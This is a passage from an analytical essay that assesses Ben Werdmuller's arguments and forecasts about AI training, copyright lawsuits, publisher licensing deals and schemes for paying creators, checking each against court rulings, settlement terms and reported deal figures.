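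Courts have also been less certain than Werdmuller that pirated copies are "unambiguous theft." Meta had used them too, but *Training on Trial* (2026) explains that Chhabria didn't consider the unlawful source decisive. He treated the downloads as part of training that was fair use. Alsup took the contrary view in the Anthropic case, but no appeals court will review it there because Anthropic settled.

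Werdmuller also claimed that many publishers "took the money for themselves" from the settlement, even when the rights had gone back to the author. This can't have been literally true in early September, because nobody had been paid yet. The first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The settlement's administrator also pays authors and publishers separately, so most authors don't depend on a publisher to forward their share.

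For most books, the rules are fairly favorable to authors. The award is about $3,100 a book, which author and publisher share equally unless their contract sets different terms. According to the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, authors whose rights have reverted receive all of it, and authors who never filed a claim still get their share if their publisher filed one. But publishers will do very well too. Strauss (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement Update*, reports that Bloomsbury expected $21 million for 14,087 titles, and that some writers were angry that publishers would get even half.

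Werdmuller's claim comes closest to the truth for textbooks. The equal split doesn't apply to them by default, and publishers could claim a larger share without showing a contract unless the author objected. In October the Textbook and Academic Authors Association (TAA) told the court that publishers were in many cases claiming 85% to 95%, as Albanese (2026) reports in *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*. Some did so even where the rights appeared to have reverted. An author who objects has to negotiate with the publisher and, if that fails, go to a court-appointed referee, and a lawyer may cost more than the award. The association heard mainly from authors with complaints, so its letter doesn't show how common such claims are, but educational authors make up roughly a quarter of the class. At least one publisher has backed down, as TAA reports in *Macmillan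 Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works*.

Werdmuller could more fairly say that some publishers, mostly in disputes over textbooks, tried to take money that probably belonged to authors, and that many of those disputes were still open in late October.

### How his forecast has fared

In August 2023, Werdmuller expected the *New York Times* to sue OpenAI. It did so four months later, but the court still hasn't decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is hearing the case with about a dozen similar ones, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to rule without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) sets out the arguments. OpenAI relies on the Anthropic and Meta rulings, and cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers don't replace the paper's work. The *Times* replies that the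 authors in those cases never showed that AI output competed with their books, and says it can show that AI output competes with its journalism.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers suing OpenAI are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. On 6 November Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, lists EFF as supporting OpenAI and ProPublica, Werdmuller's employer until July, as supporting the publishers. Axios expected a ruling within months.

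On 29 September the Third Circuit, an appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled for the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built an AI legal search engine. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that Ross trained its tool on questions that contractors had written from Thomson Reuters' headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The tool's answers contained only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns.

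Ross's training looks acceptable under the view Werdmuller had set out a few weeks earlier, because the software analysed text and its output reproduced none of the headnotes. The court still ruled that this was not fair use, because Ross had copied the headnotes to build a direct competitor with a very similar purpose. EFF had also misjudged the case, writing in an earlier post that an appeals court was unlikely to uphold the decision against Ross. American law may therefore be stricter about training than Werdmuller now is. But the judges stressed that Ross's tool wasn't generative AI, and their ruling doesn't bind Stein, who sits in another circuit.

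The ruling doesn't confirm Werdmuller's prediction either, because his prediction was about a case against a company that makes large language models. Authors and publishers suing those companies have won $1.5 billion over piracy but lost both California rulings on training. He was right that a publisher would bring a major case, but whether he predicted the right winner is still unknown. Stein's decision may not settle the question, since the losing side will almost certainly appeal.

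## Who should be paid, and how

If Judge Stein rules for the publishers, OpenAI will owe money to companies like the *New York Times*, but copyright law doesn't require those companies to share it with the reporters who wrote the articles. Werdmuller wrote about a similar problem in February 2024, just after 404 Media reported that Automattic, which runs the blogging services WordPress.com and Tumblr, was about to sell its users' posts to OpenAI and the image-generator company Midjourney.

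### Platforms and publishers

In *Platforms are selling your work to AI vendors with impunity*, Werdmuller argued that platforms' incentives are "more or less aligned" with those of AI vendors, while publishers' are not. A platform such as WordPress.com makes its money by carrying other people's posts. It already has a licence to years of writing by millions of users, and AI vendors have suddenly made that licence valuable. A publisher's main asset is the work itself, which is slow and expensive to produce, so selling it cheaply to a company that may replace it is a much bigger risk.

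The last three years haven't fit Werdmuller's distinction neatly. Reddit licenses its pages to Google and OpenAI but is suing Anthropic and Perplexity, and several large publishers also license to one AI company while suing another. Both kinds of company seem willing to sell at the right price. The distinction is more useful for seeing who loses from a bad deal. A newspaper that sells its archive too cheaply hurts its own business, but a platform can sell its users' posts and lose very little.

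Werdmuller called the Automattic plan "kind of a bait and switch", because WordPress.com's terms told users that they kept ownership of their posts. He thought a reasonable person would infer that the company wouldn't license those posts to an AI vendor. That inference is shaky, since users can own their posts and still have given the platform broad permission to reuse them. He also cited authors' moral rights under the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, but those are rights to be credited and to object to distortion of the work, not to be paid. His better complaint was that Automattic seemed ready to exempt its premium customers, including large newsrooms, while selling free users' posts by default.

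### What the deals are worth

Werdmuller gave two sums in that post. Reddit had made content deals worth $203 million in total, while OpenAI's offers to news companies tended to top out at $5 million each. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, likewise puts OpenAI's 2024 offers at between $1 million and $5 million a year. Some publishers have done far better. These are among the largest and smallest reported figures in Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public relations outlet's tracker that runs to 26 November 2026:

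| Seller | Buyer | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13 million a year for three years |
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | $5–10 million a year |
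| *Times of India*'s publisher | OpenAI | About $5 million a year |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million a year |

Only about one in five deals in the tracker has a public price, and most of those prices come from press reports that the two parties haven't both confirmed. A small newsroom can also learn little from them about what it could expect. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Google's paid pilot is broader, covering more than 400 publications by October 2026, but the company hasn't disclosed what it pays them.

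### The Napster forecast

On the day the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, Werdmuller compared OpenAI to Napster, the file-sharing service that let people download songs without paying until copyright lawsuits shut it down in 2001. Napster showed what listeners wanted, and Spotify and Apple Music later provided it legally. He was "certain" that AI would follow the same pattern, with powerful models trained under real licensing agreements. But he thought somebody other than OpenAI would have to arrange them, and guessed that it would be a company whose name starts with "A" or a newcomer.

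The guess about the letter has been reasonably accurate. Amazon pays the *New York Times*, Apple has a deal with News Corp, and Anthropic reportedly signed the Associated Press in November 2026, though neither party has confirmed it. The rest of the forecast has been less accurate. OpenAI, which he compared to Napster, accounts for more of the deals in Everything-PR's tracker than any other vendor. No leading vendor has built the equivalent of Spotify, which needs a licence for the songs it plays. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) describes how vendors license work from some large companies but often scrape smaller owners' work without paying.

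Many of the deals are less about training than about letting a chatbot look up a publisher's articles and quote or summarize them in its answers. The reported Anthropic deal, for example, would supply Claude with live election results. ProRata may be the closest thing to what Werdmuller predicted. It is a small company whose search tool answers only from licensed content, and it gives publishers half of the revenue. But publishers embed the tool in their own sites, and it doesn't compete with ChatGPT.

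Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the licensing standard RSL, made the same comparison to the Reuters Institute in 2026, calling Napster "a parasite on the industry". The comparison leaves out that the music companies got their licences because they could sue Napster and win. Publishers don't yet know whether they can do the same over AI training.

Werdmuller never expected licensing to save journalism. In May 2024 he endorsed an article's warning that "nobody is coming to save the news industry", and added that software companies "just want the training data" and don't value an article more because somebody checked and edited it.

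Werdmuller was much happier that summer, when Perplexity offered publishers a share of its advertising revenue whenever its answers featured their work. He had criticised the company in June for disguising its crawler, but now he wrote, "Now we're talking." He imagined a web on which any publisher could sign up and earn money as a source. Automattic joined for WordPress.com and planned to share the revenue with its customers, though Werdmuller wondered whether people with free accounts would receive any of it.

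Payment by use has since spread. Microsoft runs a marketplace that pays publishers this way, and Amazon has a usage-based deal with Reach, which owns the *Mirror*. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* describes changing the company's pay-per-crawl scheme into "Pay Per Use", which bases payment on a page's value to an answer instead of the number of times a crawler loads it. Werdmuller was right that Perplexity had set a precedent, but publishers had still brought around six lawsuits against it by May 2026, according to Press Gazette.

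### How much reaches the people who did the work

In his September 2026 post on the *Seattle Times* and *Newsday* lawsuits, Werdmuller complained that the licensing deals were "corporate deals". He wrote that journalists and freelancers see little of the money, though it theoretically helps their employers stay in business and keep employing them.

The public evidence mostly supports him. Jia and colleagues collected 73 data deals and found only six that mention a revenue share for the people who made the material. Fifteen deals without such a share had disclosed payments totaling at least $677.3 million. Only one of the six with a share had a public figure, which was $2,500. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because any payments to creators from the other five are undisclosed. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) found that seven of 24 major deals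 paid the original creators.

*Le Monde* and HarperCollins are exceptions. Journalists at *Le Monde* get 25% of its AI revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit to union leverage. HarperCollins licensed books for $5,000 each and split the money equally with the authors. In both cases the writers already had a contract with the company selling their work.

AI companies also pay some writers directly to produce new training data. Werdmuller didn't see this as a solution. In a comment on *AI data training companies like Scale AI are hiring poets*, he wrote that the companies hired the poets "to eliminate the possibility of being paid for their own work".

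### The AI dividend

Payments could bypass publishers and go to everyone. *The AI Dividend* (2023), an essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, proposes a scheme modeled on Alaska's, which pays each resident a yearly share of the state's oil wealth. Large AI companies would pay a fee for everything their models produce, starting at a tenth of a cent per word, and the government would divide the money equally among Americans.

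Schneier and Raghavan chose equal shares because nobody can tell whose writing contributed to a given answer. They also feared that paying people by the amount they write would encourage "endless drivel". They expected the dividend to reach a couple of hundred dollars a year. To pay each person $200, AI companies would have to generate 200,000 words subject to the fee per recipient each year. A commenter on Schneier's blog calculated that the fee would multiply the price of one of OpenAI's cheaper models by about 350.

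"I respect Bruce Schneier a great deal, but I hate this proposal," Werdmuller responded. His first objection was that vendors had used the work of people all over the world, but only Americans would be paid. Raghavan and Schneier (2023) addressed this in *The AI Dividend*, a policy outline published alongside the essay, arguing that other countries could charge their own fees and that data from a country is most valuable in the models used there. That might work for Germany, but it would do little for people in a country where few can afford AI services, even if vendors had trained on a great deal of their writing, so Werdmuller's objection still holds.

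His second objection was that companies should pay when they scrape, not when somebody uses the model. He didn't explain why, and it's hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for Perplexity's scheme, which pays at the point of use. But publishers chose to join Perplexity's programme, whereas authors couldn't refuse the dividend's compulsory licence, which would let any company that paid the fee train on public data. For somebody who thinks training needs consent, that is a much stronger reason to reject the plan than either of his objections.

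### A "new deal for creators"

Werdmuller proposed his own alternative in the September 2026 post, writing that "we probably need a new deal for creators" and that it would have to cover contracts, infrastructure and law.

Under the first part, an AI vendor would pay a studio or publisher, whose union contract would require it to pay its writers. His example is the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, which won its first AI terms in September 2023 after a 148-day strike, according to DLA Piper (2023). Studios promised to disclose any AI output in material they give writers, and not to force writers to use AI tools. Werdmuller adds that studios can't use AI to dilute a writer's pay. But Fortune (2023) noted that the contract didn't stop studios from training AI on scripts they own, and only preserved the writers' right to argue that such training exploits their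 work.

Werdmuller says the Writers Guild of America's 2026 contract requires studios to tell writers in writing if they plan to use scripts for AI training, and lets the writers raise the question of payment. The clause is narrower than that. Under the *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026), a studio has to notify the Guild only if it grants a paid licence to an unaffiliated company that will use the scripts to train a commercial AI system open to the public. A studio that trains its own model doesn't have to give notice under this clause. After a notice, the Guild can ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

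So the writers have won talks about payment, but no guaranteed share of the money. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* cites people with knowledge of the negotiations who said the studios didn't want to set rates for AI licences this time. The contract runs until May 2030. The Guild is one of the stronger unions in the creative industries, and Werdmuller acknowledges that most creative workers don't have a union. He would like that to change, but some of them, such as bloggers, have no employer to bargain with.

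Licensing infrastructure is meant to help independent creators set terms for their work and collect payment through a shared organization. Werdmuller compares RSL to ASCAP, an American society that licenses its members' songs and distributes the royalties. A vendor would pay the RSL Collective for one blanket licence, and the Collective would pay the sites. About 1,500 media organizations had joined by the time Leeds spoke to the Reuters Institute, but the licence wasn't yet active. Werdmuller notes that no major vendor has agreed to comply.

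Denmark has tried collective bargaining on a national scale. Nearly all of its news publishers negotiate through one body, DPCMO, so a vendor can't make a deal with the largest newspaper and ignore the others. DPCMO has interim deals with Google and other search engines, but none with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, says OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish journalism but won't pay for it. DPCMO announced a lawsuit in February 2026. No Danish publisher has the kind of OpenAI deal that rivals elsewhere in Europe have. Collective bargaining includes smaller publishers in negotiations, but it can't make a vendor negotiate if the vendor thinks it can use the articles for free.

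A collective would also have to decide how to divide the money. ProRata can estimate how much of an answer came from each publisher, because its tool looks up their articles before answering. Nobody can reliably do this for training, where millions of works each change the model slightly. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"* concludes that each author's payment would be tiny and that intermediaries would keep most of the benefit.

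That leaves law, and Werdmuller wants a rule that stops publishers from keeping all the money from licensing creative work. He recommends the European Union's 2019 copyright directive as a model. It requires member states to ensure that authors who license or transfer their rights receive appropriate and proportionate pay. It also entitles journalists to part of what online services pay publishers for using their articles. Under such a rule, the vendor would still pay the publisher, but the publisher would owe the author a share.

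The directive has been a weaker model in practice than on paper. Techdirt says that few EU countries implemented the journalists' share, and calls the sums involved negligible. People can also dispute what share is "appropriate". If an American court finds that training is fair use, a vendor may never pay the publisher, which would leave journalists with nothing to share.

Werdmuller would also require vendors to disclose what they train on. Without that disclosure, an author can't know whether anyone owes her money. Vendors may not always know themselves. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, which found that over 70% lacked licence information and that the licences listed were often wrong. Werdmuller doubts that the current American government, which he describes as aligned with the AI vendors, will allow these changes.

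### One Reddit post

Werdmuller sees a problem with his own plan. He writes that if Reddit adopts RSL, Reddit will receive the revenue, but the users who wrote the posts probably won't.

Suppose a woman writes a careful answer on Reddit about repairing a washing machine. When she joined, she accepted terms that let Reddit reuse her posts. Reddit includes her answer in the pages it licenses to Google for about $60 million a year, and a model learns from it, but she receives nothing. Jia and colleagues report that none of the $203 million from Reddit's early data licences went to the volunteers who wrote the content.

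None of the three parts of the new deal clearly helps her. She isn't an employee, so she has no union contract. RSL pays whoever runs the site. A law modelled on the EU directive might give her a claim, but only if it treated a free account on a website like a contract between an author and a publisher.

Reddit couldn't pay her much even if it were generous. If it split half of Google's $60 million equally among ten million contributors, each would get $3 a year. Paying more for longer or more popular posts would help a few people, but it would also encourage the drivel that Schneier and Raghavan worried about. She would probably value the right to keep her answer out of the sale more than the $3, but a payment scheme doesn't give her that right.

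### Data collectives

In his February 2024 post, Werdmuller urged bloggers and other small publishers to band together, since few could afford to sue alone. He returned to the idea in July 2026 in *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?*, a response to Rina Chandran's article in Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West. A data collective pools its members' data and sets the terms on which others may use it.

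His main example comes from Pakistan, where Meesum Alam worked with communities to collect voice recordings in 39 at-risk languages. The communities made the recordings free for research and other non-commercial purposes, but companies that wanted to profit from them had to negotiate, as Meta did. Werdmuller also describes collectively owned data from Africa that includes creative works in more than 20 languages that mainstream linguistic frameworks don't recognize. He praises the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which lets communities share such work without giving up their right to benefit from it. "Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for raising and reviving the community.

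Mozilla Data Collective is a platform for publishing data on terms like these. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026), it hosts hundreds of datasets in more than 300 languages. A community can share its data openly, limit it to research, restrict it to certain countries or charge for it. The community keeps the whole fee, and the buyer pays Mozilla's platform separately. In June 2026, though, the system for setting prices and collecting payments was not yet available.

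These communities have an advantage over most writers because a company can't scrape recordings of a language that hardly appears on the web, so it has to ask for them. A newspaper's account of an election is much easier to replace with somebody else's. Werdmuller seems aware of this. He writes that communities tend to overestimate the value of their data, and adds, "looking at you, news". The Pakistani model therefore doesn't show that bloggers could get similar terms by organizing.

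Charging according to the buyer partly answers an objection to all licensing, which is that large catalogue owners collect most of the money and only rich vendors can afford to pay them. Werdmuller accepted the first half of this objection in September 2026, when he worried about handing new powers to Disney, and his answer was to make publishers share. Charging according to the buyer is his best answer to the second half. If public-interest models train free and large companies pay, licensing doesn't have to shut out a university or a nonprofit. But he doesn't say what a commercial startup should pay, since it is neither a public-interest project nor a technology giant. Collectives would also need a way to stop a large company from using the free copy, or from building its product on a public-interest model that had already trained on it.

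Werdmuller worries that the gates could harm the people they protect. He writes that if everyone uses models that lack a language, its speakers' culture could become even more marginal. He hopes that companies will pay to avoid losing users to public-interest competitors that have the data. That may be optimistic for a language with few speakers and few paying customers, since a large vendor might not notice losing them. He also expects some communities to do the opposite and publish records of their cultures for any model to use, so that no vendor has an excuse to leave them out.
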